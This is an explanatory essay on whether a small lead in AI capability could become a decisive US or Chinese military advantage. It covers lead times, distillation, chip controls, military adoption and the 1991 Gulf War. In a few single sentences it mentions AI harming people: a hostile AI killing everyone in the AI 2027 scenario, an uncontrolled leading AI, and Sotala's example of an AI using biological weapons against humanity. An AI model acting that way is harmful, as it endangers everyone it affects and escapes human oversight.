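# How small AI capability edges could become decisive military advantages

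## What a small edge and a decisive advantage mean

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and strategists believe that a country with slightly better AI than its rival could win a war by a wide margin, or even destroy the rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. Others think a slight lead in AI would matter about as much as a slight lead in anything else. Most of the debate concerns the United States and China.

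Military results may jump even if AI improves smoothly, with developers adding computing power and getting somewhat better systems each year. For example, an air defence that stops 95 missiles in 100 lets five through, and one that stops 90 lets ten through, so a five-point difference in the interception rate doubles the number of hits. Gradual progress in software could, at least in principle, suddenly change who wins.

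### How to measure an edge

A capability edge is a difference in what two sides' AI systems can do on a given date. Analysts measure it in time, task performance or computing power. The same edge can look trivial when measured in months and enormous when measured in computing power.

An edge can be measured in time as lead time, which is how long the side behind needs to reach the leader's present level. The Cipher Brief's 2026 article *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* puts Chinese open models (which anyone can download and run) three to six months behind the best American ones, and cites an estimate of closer to seven months from the research group Epoch AI.

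Performance measures compare the systems directly, for example by how often each one finds a flaw in a program or how much it speeds up a team of researchers. They are closest to what a military planner wants to know, but the results vary by task.

Computing power is the easiest edge to count. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, the United States has more than four thousand data centres to China's four hundred or so, and its big AI operators spend five times as much. The institute also considers this advantage less decisive than it looks. In December 2025 the White House let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. At the time, 18 of the world's 20 largest computing clusters ran mainly on chips of that generation. Counting data centres is also a crude way to measure computing power. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju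 and colleagues (2026), proposes two finer measures. The first is the rate at which a country can keep producing AI output of a given quality. The second is how long it takes a government to get computing power running after deciding to commandeer it.

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, describes a gap on all of these scales. In the scenario's August 2027, China is two months behind the United States. AI makes Chinese AI research ten times as fast and American AI research 25 times as fast. China has 10 percent of the world's computing power, and American companies have 70 percent. If American research ran at 10 to 25 times its old pace over those two months, the two-month lead amounts to 20 to 50 months of progress in AI methods at the old pace.

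### What counts as decisive

Writers use "decisive" for several different achievements. The most modest is winning battles with few losses. The usual measure is the exchange ratio, which is enemy losses divided by one's own. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), an essay series by a former OpenAI employee, cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi ones, an exchange ratio of nearly 100 to 1.

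A decisive military advantage is superiority large enough to win a war against a particular rival with losses the winner is willing to accept. A peer, meaning a rival of comparable wealth and strength, is much harder to defeat than a weaker one. Good weapons and software don't guarantee a decisive advantage. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, judges that strategic air power, even with the help of AI, failed yet again in the war on Iran.

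The highest bar is a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Pablo points out in *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, that a technology good enough to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. An actor can also have such an advantage without using it. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander compares superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds) to the atomic bomb in 1947, when the mathematician John von Neumann wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union and win outright, but the United States did not attack.

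A country could win every battle and lose the war, or beat its main rival and still be far from ruling the world. Aschenbrenner nonetheless goes from the rout of Iraq to "complete dominance", even over nuclear powers, in about three pages. Much of the evidence in this debate is about winning battles with few losses, and it does not carry over to the larger claims about winning wars or dominating the world.

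### Steep responses

A response is steep when a small change in capability produces a large change in outcome, at least over some range. In tennis, a player who wins 55 percent of points, whoever is serving, will win about 62 percent of games, 82 percent of sets and 91 percent of best-of-three matches, because her small advantage on each point accumulates. The response is much flatter for a player who wins 65 percent of points. She almost never loses a match, so improving to 70 percent gains her next to nothing.

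A toy formula shows how steeply combat results may have to respond to a small edge for that edge to be decisive. Suppose one side's systems are better by a fraction *e* on some agreed scale, and the exchange ratio is (1 + *e*)^*k*, where a higher *k* means a steeper response. With a 10 percent edge, the exchange ratio is 1.1 to 1 when *k* = 1, which hardly anyone would notice, and nearly 2 to 1 when *k* = 7. To reproduce the coalition's tank losses in 1991 from the same edge, *k* would have to be about 48. Real capability has no agreed scale, so the numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that results as lopsided as those of 1991 usually need a large gap as well as a steep response.

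Steepness can also come in earlier, in the way AI itself responds to more money and computing power. Pruet and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- **Gentle improvement.** Capabilities rise gradually with resources. People who regard AI as a "normal technology" expect this.
- **Abrupt improvement.** Capabilities jump at certain levels of resources. This possibility is behind the fear that a small lead in reaching superintelligence would be decisive.
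- **"Spiky" AI.** Systems become extraordinary in narrow areas. Pruet and colleagues' example is the rapid improvement of models in cyber security.

The difference between a small edge and a decisive advantage matters because it changes the incentive to attack. Imagine two countries, a leader that can race ahead or agree to rough parity, and a laggard that can never catch up but can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI programme. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the laggard loses more by attacking than by waiting. If AI quickly brings a decisive advantage, the laggard may expect that advantage to hurt it more than a war now would. The leader wants to keep its lead either way, since AI is useful in peacetime. Presumably the laggard acts on what it believes, so expecting an abrupt jump could lead it to launch a preventive attack even if the jump would never have come.

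These cases concern how resources turn into AI capability. How capability turns into military outcomes is a separate matter, and those outcomes can change sharply even when AI improves gradually. Uneven AI capabilities also make it harder to say who is ahead, because a country could trail on most tests and lead in the field that decides the opening hours of a war. Pruet and colleagues note, however, that leading models have so far tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at about the same time. If that continues, whoever crosses one important threshold first will probably cross many of them first.

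### The argument in five premises

To get from a small capability edge to a decisive military advantage, five things have to be true:

1. **The lead lasts.** The country in front stays in front long enough to exploit its position, despite theft, copying and the rival's own research.
2. **The lead reaches the armed forces.** Better models become better weapons, plans or cyber attacks while they are still better.
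3. **Some military contest magnifies it.** At least one important kind of fighting responds steeply to the difference.
4. **The rival cannot answer in time.** It finds no countermeasure, cannot make up the difference with numbers, and does not strike first.
5. **Superiority brings victory.** Success in that contest makes the enemy give in, or leaves it unable to resist, at a price the winner will pay.

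Because the argument needs every premise to hold, its conclusion is less likely than any one of them. Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about a 33% chance (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). But meeting one premise by a wide margin can make another easier to meet. A longer lead leaves more time to equip the forces, and a surprise attack that works within hours gives the rival no time to respond, whatever it could have built in a year.

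In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call the strong version of this argument the "dominance doctrine". As they describe it, AI takes over AI research, so even a small lead starts to grow and rivals can no longer close it. The leader then uses its AI to develop new weapons and defences, and neutralises its opponents cheaply and with little risk to itself. They contrast this with a "replacement doctrine", whose adherents expect AI to take over much human work without enabling any one power to prevail over all the others.

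Aschenbrenner claims that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's advantage over Iraq, because he expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to do decades of military research in a few years. In a fast enough "intelligence explosion", where AI rapidly improves AI, he says a lead of "mere months" might be enough. He thinks even nuclear deterrents would fail, because better sensors would find the submarines, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage the weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

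This is mostly an argument about the speed of research. Aschenbrenner says the coalition of 1991 had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and he claims that AI would produce a gap of that size in much less time. If so, the two armies would already be wildly unequal when they met, and the fighting would not need to magnify a small difference. Supporting his claim therefore requires evidence about the pace of AI research, whereas a claim that two nearly equal armies would get wildly unequal results requires evidence about combat. He also gives a reason to doubt that the lead would last, since he writes that security at American AI companies is so poor that China could steal the key methods or the finished models.

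In *AI 2027*, governments come to believe this idea. China's leaders conclude that "small differences in AI capabilities today mean critical gaps in military capability tomorrow", and American defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead would be enough to leave an opponent blind and defenceless. Kokotajlo had argued in 2019 that even a gradual takeoff could end in a decisive strategic advantage. On the AI 2027 website, he and his co-authors go further, writing in their list of takeaways that the leading country accumulates a decisive technological and military advantage "by default", so that the race ends in war, a deal or effective surrender. The story never shows whether a small lead would be militarily decisive. In one ending a hostile AI kills everyone, and in the other the United States strikes a bargain with China's AI.

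### The doubters

Sceptics dispute different premises. The Cipher Brief's article accepts that America leads in AI but calls the lead practically meaningless in military terms, because armed forces need years to adopt what laboratories can do today. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* describes the American lead as fragile and doubts that being first will prove decisive once powerful models are easy to get. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) supposes that one country builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide variety of tasks. Even then, dominance would not follow automatically, because the country would have to turn its AI into wealth, power and influence, and sometimes that might prove unworkable. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (2026) asks for a "theory of victory" linking AI to success in war.

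In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) raise the most direct objection to the idea that a small lead could be decisive. They number the levels of AI capability from 1 upwards and suggest that proponents of a race seem to imagine some level N at which AI gives a decisive strategic advantage over anyone with weaker AI, including a rival at level N−1. Such a level may not exist. A country with very advanced AI might well be able to dominate one that had only today's systems, but not one that was a single level behind. A decisive advantage might require the leader to be at level 30 while its rival is at 15.

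Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give reasons why such a wide gap would be hard to open. A rival can steal a model, and they doubt that AI companies will soon be secure enough to prevent it. A rival that expects to be dominated has a strong motive for sabotage or missile strikes on data centres. An intelligence explosion could open the gap quickly, but it would also raise the risk that nobody controls the leading AI, in which case no country would have the advantage. They say none of these reasons is conclusive, and they accept that AI that finds ever better training methods could produce a substantial lead.

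Aschenbrenner could accept their main point, since he expects the leader to climb many levels while the rival climbs few. Their objection is also about world domination, and a smaller gap might be enough to win one war against one rival. But it does give a way to estimate how long a lead is needed. The gap in levels is roughly the lead time multiplied by the number of levels the leader gains each month. If domination takes a gap of 15 levels, a three-month lead is enough only if the leader gains at least five levels a month. At one level a month, the leader would need a 15-month lead.

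## How long an AI lead lasts

The first premise is that the leading country stays ahead long enough to use its lead. How long it needs depends on how fast everyone is moving. Kokotajlo (2019) tried to estimate this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, years before he co-wrote *AI 2027*, and later withdrew part of his argument.

### The 30-year lead

Kokotajlo was answering people who expected a "soft takeoff", in which AI changes the world quickly but without a sudden jump, and who therefore thought nobody could get far ahead. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had described such a future as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo accepted this description but argued there was still at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world.

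Kokotajlo thought that several times in the past 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was stronger than the entire world of 1910 by the equivalent of about 400 chess rating points, a gap at which the stronger player wins about 90 percent of the time. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and fighter planes would beat planes 30 years older until they ran out of ammunition. If a 30-year lead was decisive then, a three-year lead should be decisive when progress is ten times as fast, and a lead of 0.3 years (about 16 weeks) when it is a hundred times as fast.

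Kokotajlo acknowledges that this is an argument by analogy. No great power of the industrial age was ever 30 years ahead of another, so there is no example of such a lead being used against a peer. New weapons often spread quickly between peers. HMS *Dreadnought* made every older battleship obsolete in 1906, including Britain's own, and Germany had ships of the same type within three years. Kokotajlo also overstates short leads through an arithmetic error. He equates a six-month lead in his fast future with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times the speed, it equals 5 to 50 years. Six months would meet his 30-year standard only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

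Kokotajlo argues that a project could get that far ahead without doing more research than the rest of the world combined, by hoarding its discoveries. The leading project uses every public discovery as well as its own secret ones, while each rival has only the public discoveries and its own smaller hoard. The leader can then know more than anyone else even if most discoveries happen elsewhere. He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because they depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States.

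### Counting in ideas and counting in months

A few months later Kokotajlo noticed a mistake in his argument. He had shown that the leader's stock of secret ideas would tend to grow, and had assumed that its lead in time would not shrink. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival discovers 100 ideas a year, it is a year behind. If its research speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, it can discover the same 100 in about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 secret ideas.

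He compares the two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If both projects keep everything secret, the distance between the cars grows, but the second car still passes each point three seconds after the first. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks greatly. Keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

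Kokotajlo still believes that faster progress shortens the lead needed for a decisive strategic advantage, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common. He no longer claims that such a lead would probably last as progress speeds up.

However, military strength may depend on the ideas themselves, in which case the shrinking number of months matters less. A weapon that the enemy cannot yet build or counter works equally well whether the enemy is a year or five weeks behind, provided the war ends before the enemy catches up. Kokotajlo acknowledged that this might be a better way to set up the problem. But a small lead still falls far short of the 30-year lead in the original argument. At 100 ideas a year, 30 years is 3,000 ideas, and a leader that has hoarded 100 ideas has a thirtieth of that, however fast progress becomes.

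So the hoard has to grow, and how fast it grows depends on how much of the world's research the leader does in secret. Kokotajlo guesses that it would probably be enough for a single company to do 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. In the toy example, if the world's research runs at ten times the old pace, that company hoards 300 ideas a year and needs ten years to collect 3,000. At a hundred times the old pace, it needs one year. The 30 percent threshold therefore looks reasonable near the fast end of Christiano's range, but much too low near the slow end, even if rivals never rediscover any of the leader's secrets.

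Christiano doubted that a company could keep its technology to itself for long, because it would earn less than competitors that sell theirs, buy less computing power and fall behind. But he thought it quite possible that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war handily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. A government doesn't have to sell anything, because it can fund a secret project by taxing a booming economy. For a war between the United States and China, this concession matters more than the dispute about companies. It also concerns winning a war, which requires less than the world domination in Kokotajlo's argument.

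The lead may not have to be broad either. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Kaj Sotala argues that an AI needs only some offensive capability that overpowers the defences against it. Where attack is easier than defence, a relatively small edge in one crucial skill might be enough, even without a sudden takeoff. His example is an AI that uses biological weapons against humanity, and he notes that countries avoid such weapons because a plague could spread back to them. A government would need an attack that spared its own side, but if it found one, its lead would only have to last as long as the attack.

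### How far apart the published models are

Outsiders can measure how long other developers take to match the best released models, though they can't count the ideas developers keep secret. Most of these measurements compare open (or open-weight) models with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer. This comparison is a rough proxy for the gap between China and the United States, because the strongest open models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American.

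*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by finding how long ago a closed model first reached the same score on an index of many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on November 4, and the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Several earlier flagship open models were two to six months behind at release. Epoch AI, using a different index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

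The lag is longer in cyber security. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimated it at six to seven months in October. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, between two OpenAI models released in March (157) and April (162). The leading closed models had by then reached 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, gives a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

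Public tests may understate how far followers lag, because developers can train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions.

These leads are short by Kokotajlo's 30-year standard. A seven-month lead would be decisive only if progress were about 50 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. A three-month lead would require progress about 120 times as fast, which is above the top of Christiano's range. But a month's lead is now a larger gap in capability than it used to be. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its general index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Four months of progress used to add 2 points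 and now adds nearly 5.

None of these figures measures the gap between the two countries' best AI. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyber attacks on its own, and gave it only to selected defenders. A comparable downloadable model arrived about five months later, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that some American laboratories are slowing their releases over security risks while Chinese ones continue, which would make the American lead look smaller than it is. China may have unpublished models as well. A country whose open models score poorly may still have advanced AI.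 The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, nearly twice as far as Kimi.

The gap between armed forces could be even wider, or the force with the older model could be ahead. A military that already uses last year's model in its headquarters may be better off than one whose contractors are still testing this year's.

### What shortens a lead

The cheapest way to catch up is distillation, which means training a weaker "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Elbaum (2026) explains in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that the copier can simply question the teacher and collect the answers, without breaking into anything, so even a closed model is exposed. He cites a 2023 Stanford project that produced a capable instruction-following model for $600, while the Llama model it was built on cost $82,000 to train. Elbaum considers distillation a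 major reason the gap between the top American and Chinese models on one popular leaderboard fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent, despite American chip controls.

OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to copy in 2026, which provides a rough test of his view. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, its next flagship, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, relays a report that Moonshot switched to those models after OpenAI and Anthropic blocked its access. The account of Z.ai's delay relies on anonymous sources, but both stories suggest that distillation saves Chinese developers a meaningful amount of time. Distillation is unlikely to fully explain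 their success, though. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* gives a simpler explanation, that Z.ai is very good at building models and has been doing it for longer than almost anyone. When its flagship was delayed, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on a much smaller existing model, and said that a new design let it match models about three or four times its size.

Distillation also takes time to begin, because nobody can copy a model's answers until they have access to it. Elbaum therefore wants the Pentagon to post liaisons inside the AI companies and arrange a period of exclusive access before breakthrough models go on sale. That would lengthen the military lead without speeding up research, but it would delay some of the companies' income.

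Theft could erase a lead quickly, and the public evidence about it is poor. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo says security experts at major AI laboratories have told him that the Chinese Communist Party has probably already penetrated those laboratories. This claim is second-hand, and it doesn't establish that anyone has stolen a leading model. A thief would also need time to learn to use a stolen model, which could take up much of the lead if it is only 16 weeks.

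Leads also shrink when developers publish their models and research. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so any country with enough chips to run it has a model about three months behind the best closed ones by Raschka's measure, even if that country has never trained a large model itself. Published research has the same effect as the wind in Kokotajlo's analogy. It helps the leader too, but it makes up a larger share of what the followers know.

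### What lengthens a lead

The strongest reason to expect a longer lead is that AI may do the research. In *AI 2027*, the leader's research runs at 25 times the old pace and the rival's at 10 times. Each month the leader gains another 15 months of progress at the old pace, which the rival needs a month and a half to make up, so the lead grows by a month and a half every month. If AI sped up both sides equally and at the same time, the distance between them would stay the same, but the rival would cover it sooner, so the lead in months would shrink.

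The leader's advantage depends on having AI that can do research its rival's AI cannot. Mantell and Stewart describe a test in which Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, such as writing short research reports and designing studies. No model reliably met Epoch AI's standards. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis, and fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. The open models struggled even with the well-defined tasks. Because Epoch AI studies AI and does not build it, the test is weak evidence of how much these models speed up a laboratory that trains its own. But it suggests that models only a few months apart can differ enough that one gives useful research help and the other gives poor help. A lead would need a difference of that kind to reinforce itself.

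Chip controls work by slowing the rival. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in 2022. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since then, and about 10 percent to China. The gap between the two countries' published models narrowed anyway, so a sevenfold advantage in chips has not so far produced a long lead in model quality. It does let the United States run more copies of a model. If China stole the best American model tomorrow, it could run only about a seventh as many.

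The controls may be starting to have more effect. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in overseas data centres, but a Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for large amounts of this computing power. The Business Times' sources say the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until 2027, and that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine months.

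If Moonshot's interval between Kimi releases lengthened to six months, and each new model arrived 64 days behind, as the last one did, the lag measured by Raschka's method would grow to about eight months before the next release. With a 12-month interval, it would reach about 14 months. Both figures assume that no other developer publishes a better open model in the meantime. Other Chinese developers probably would, unless the same rule delayed them too.

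## Turning a better model into a better military

The second premise is that the leader's armed forces get its better models while those models are still ahead. The national security leaders whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed often called adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told them that AI's military impact depends mostly on "the assimilation process". He compared a force that can't absorb new technology to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

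### How a lead can disappear on the way

Suppose an army wants to use a new model to find enemy tanks in drone footage. It first needs secure access, which means a contract with the developer and computers the enemy can't reach. It also needs data, such as footage of the right tanks in the right terrain. Engineers then have to connect the model to the drones, the radio network and the artillery. Testers have to find out how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank, and whether it misses tanks under camouflage netting. Commanders have to decide who may fire on targets the model identifies and write that into doctrine, the force's standing guidance on how to fight. Finally, crews have to train until they know when to trust the model.

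The time it takes to field a model can differ between two countries by more than the lead in models. The lead in the field equals the lead in models, plus the rival's fielding time, minus the leader's. Suppose the leader builds a model in January 2027 and the rival matches it that July. If the leader takes two years to field its model and the rival takes one, the rival's units get theirs in July 2028, six months before the leader's units do.

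Differences of this size are realistic. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) reports that Western defence programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment. The five-year gap between a fast programme and a slow one is ten times a six-month lead. Luke Pollard, Britain's minister for defence readiness, wants to cut procurement from six years to two. But these figures cover whole weapons. The AI may take much less time, because a contractor can put a newer model into a drone late in its development or after it enters service.

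### The ground war of 1991

Aschenbrenner attributes the rout of Iraq in 1991 to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The US Army's VII Corps, which did the heaviest fighting, destroyed as many as 1,350 Iraqi tanks and 1,224 armoured troop carriers. It lost at most 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire, a ratio of about 70 to 1, and 47 of its soldiers died. In the whole war the coalition lost 240 of its 795,000 troops, a loss rate less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967. The best published forecast of coalition losses was three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high.

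These figures come from *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), in which the military analyst Stephen Biddle argues that technology alone can't explain them. US Marines in M60 tanks, a 1960s design without thermal sights, lost fewer tanks than Army units with the new M1A1, even though some of the Iraqi armoured divisions they met fought back. In hundreds of mock battles at the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, units with M1A1s had almost always lost to a highly skilled American team playing an enemy with T-72s, the Soviet tank that Iraq's best divisions used.

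Many explanations of the war left out the Iraqis. According to Mueller's *The Perfect Enemy*, the coalition's commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, credited weapons, technology, training, the quality of his troops and the help of the host nation, and ignored the enemy entirely. Biddle thinks the Iraqis' lack of skill was essential to the result but not enough on its own, because earlier armies that were just as badly outclassed had inflicted at least ten times the losses. He argues that the new weapons made mistakes far more damaging, and that the Iraqis made a lot of them.

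Biddle's main example is the Battle of 73 Easting. On February 26, 1991, in a sandstorm, an American cavalry troop with nine M1 tanks and 12 lighter Bradley vehicles attacked part of a brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force. The troop hit 69 Iraqi armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle the Americans had destroyed 113, and Iraqi fire had destroyed one Bradley.

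The Guard had left its tanks on the surface and piled sand around them. American shells went through the sand, and the piles, the only landmarks on a flat plain, revealed the tanks to gunners whose thermal sights could see through the storm. The brigade's outposts also failed to warn it. After weeks of bombing, many crews mistook the first explosions for another air raid and ran to their shelters while the Americans destroyed their empty tanks.

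Analysts had rebuilt the battle in a computer simulation, which let Biddle correct the Iraqis' mistakes and take away American advantages separately:

| American side | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| As in 1991 | Exposed positions and no warning | 2 |
| As in 1991 | Exposed positions only | about 2 |
| As in 1991 | No warning only | 5 |
| As in 1991 | Neither | almost 50 |
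| No thermal sights | Exposed positions only | 39 |
| No thermal sights | Exposed positions and no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights or air supremacy | Exposed positions and no warning | 40 |
| Strung-out formation | Exposed positions and no warning | more than 25 |

With both Iraqi mistakes corrected, the Americans lost more than 70 percent of their vehicles, and Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30. The number of Iraqi losses per American loss dropped from 43 to about 0.6, although the American equipment was the same. The American thermal sights were little use because Iraqi tanks below ground level stayed hidden until the Americans were close enough for the Iraqis to see them too. Correcting only one mistake barely helped the Iraqis. Losses could change very sharply, but a change in Iraqi skill could cause this as easily as a change in American technology.

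The simulated Iraqis were better soldiers than the table suggests. Apart from the two mistakes, Biddle gave them the skill of American troops, so correcting both mistakes produced an American-quality force in Iraqi tanks. Few armies could become that good, and the simulation covered a single battle in open desert. But real crews got similar results in the Mojave. Together, the simulation and the Mojave results are fairly good evidence that a highly skilled defender can cancel out a large lead in equipment.

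Biddle answered several critics in his *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997). By his account, Daryl Press argued that technology or skill alone would have been enough. At Burqan, Marines with older equipment had beaten off an Iraqi counterattack without loss, and at Wadi al Batin, Press said, Iraqi shells couldn't penetrate the M1A1 even at very close range. Biddle replied that defenders often suffer few losses, so Burqan proves little about attacking prepared positions. At Wadi al Batin, the Iraqis did destroy four M1A1s by hitting the tanks' thinner side and rear armour.

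Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts objected that Biddle relied on one simulated battle and neglected air power. They thought the coalition won so easily because it understood the situation better than the Iraqis did. Biddle replied that the simulation takes up eight of his 40 pages, and that he counts air power as part of the coalition's technology. He added that bombing couldn't have caused most of the Iraqis' incompetence, because they had fought about as badly against Iran in the 1980s, when they faced no serious threat from the air.

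Biddle is more convincing on why the losses were so low. But Press's question bears more directly on decisive advantage, since a country only needs to win with losses it is willing to bear. The coalition would still have won easily if it had lost ten times as many soldiers, about 2,400. Biddle himself accepts that superior skill alone produced Israel's one-sided victory in 1967.

He also suspects that the Iraqis would have done about as badly with American weapons if they had used them as poorly as their own. If so, the coalition didn't need a 20-to-30-year lead to rout Iraq, and the same lead would have achieved much less against a competent army. This weakens Aschenbrenner's analogy. A few months' lead in AI should achieve even less against a rival with well-trained forces, unless AI also changes how well the two sides fight.

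### Money, reorganisation and industry

The political scientist Michael Horowitz has a general theory, called adoption-capacity theory, of why some armed forces adopt an innovation and others don't. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a summary of his book of that name, a state needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. States that can't afford an innovation may look for an ally instead, and a rich state can still fail if its armed forces won't reorganise.

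Germany could match HMS *Dreadnought* quickly because it had the money and its navy already knew how to run battleships. By contrast, good AI models are easy to get, but changing people's jobs, habits and authority to make use of them is hard. A country with slightly worse models could therefore overtake the leader by reorganising first.

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine because it has many uses and isn't itself a weapon. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, test this comparison by studying how electricity affected armed forces up to the First World War. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, spreads into many uses and needs other changes before it brings benefits. Ding and Dafoe conclude that such technologies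 raise military power broadly and slowly, partly by making industry more productive.

Electricity gave armed forces searchlights, telephones, radio and better control of naval guns, but not the death rays people in the 1890s expected. Even the useful inventions spread slowly. The US Navy could have begun adopting radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. American factories didn't electrify in earnest until the 1920s, four decades after the main inventions. During the Second World War, electrified mass production helped the United States build more than 250,000 aircraft.

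The countries with strong civilian electrical industries gained most. Russia's military trained scientists, subsidised companies and made excellent electric mines, but the country had no leading electrical firms and too few skilled people. In 1914 its army went to war with hardly any signal equipment and couldn't encrypt its messages properly. The Germans read its marching orders and captured 100,000 men at Tannenberg. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines, which needed only a small group of specialists. Ding and Dafoe therefore doubt that general backwardness explains the electrical failure. They acknowledge that this is one case and one comparison, so it can't establish a general rule.

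If AI follows the same course, a six-month lead in models will be far too short to matter. But a lead in the whole AI industry could matter a great deal, because an industry is much harder to copy than a model. Horowitz has suggested that commercial AI would spread quickly between armed forces and narrow the gap between the United States and China, but Ding and Dafoe expect it to favour the forces with the stronger industry behind them. On their view, America's sevenfold advantage in AI computing power should count for more than the gap of a few months between the two countries' models.

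### Why AI might spread faster than electricity

A developer can send a new model to every connected computer in a force overnight, whereas navies had to fit generators and cables ship by ship. Pentagon officials say the department recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release (*U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it*, 2026). Ruzic reports that German contractors send software updates based on combat feedback straight to the front in Ukraine. AI could also help with its own adoption by writing the software that connects it to older systems, running tests and coaching crews.

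All this makes a delay of decades less likely for AI. But although a model was made available in four days, officers may take years to change how they plan and fight. Units at the front may lose their connection, or lack computers powerful enough to run the model themselves. An update that reaches a whole force at once also gives every unit the same flaws, which is a good reason to test it for longer.

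The lead will probably survive best in work that people already do on computers, such as intelligence analysis, staff planning and hacking. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American military networks, has been testing whether Anthropic's Mythos can break into highly protected foreign systems. The NSA doesn't have to redesign weapons or retrain troops to use the result. But using a model to steer a missile or coordinate vehicles under fire requires every step in the tank-spotting example.

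### American and Chinese adoption

The United States nearly cut off part of its own access to leading models in 2026. In mid-July the Air Force told many of the biggest military contractors to remove all Anthropic products from their software for weapons and control systems by September 1, or risk losing all their Pentagon business. Within a month, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it*, the contractors learned they could ignore the order for now. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been feuding with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth over limits the company wanted on military use of its models. The NSA kept using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban. Its senior officials argued that losing the model would make it far harder to patch the Pentagon's own systems.

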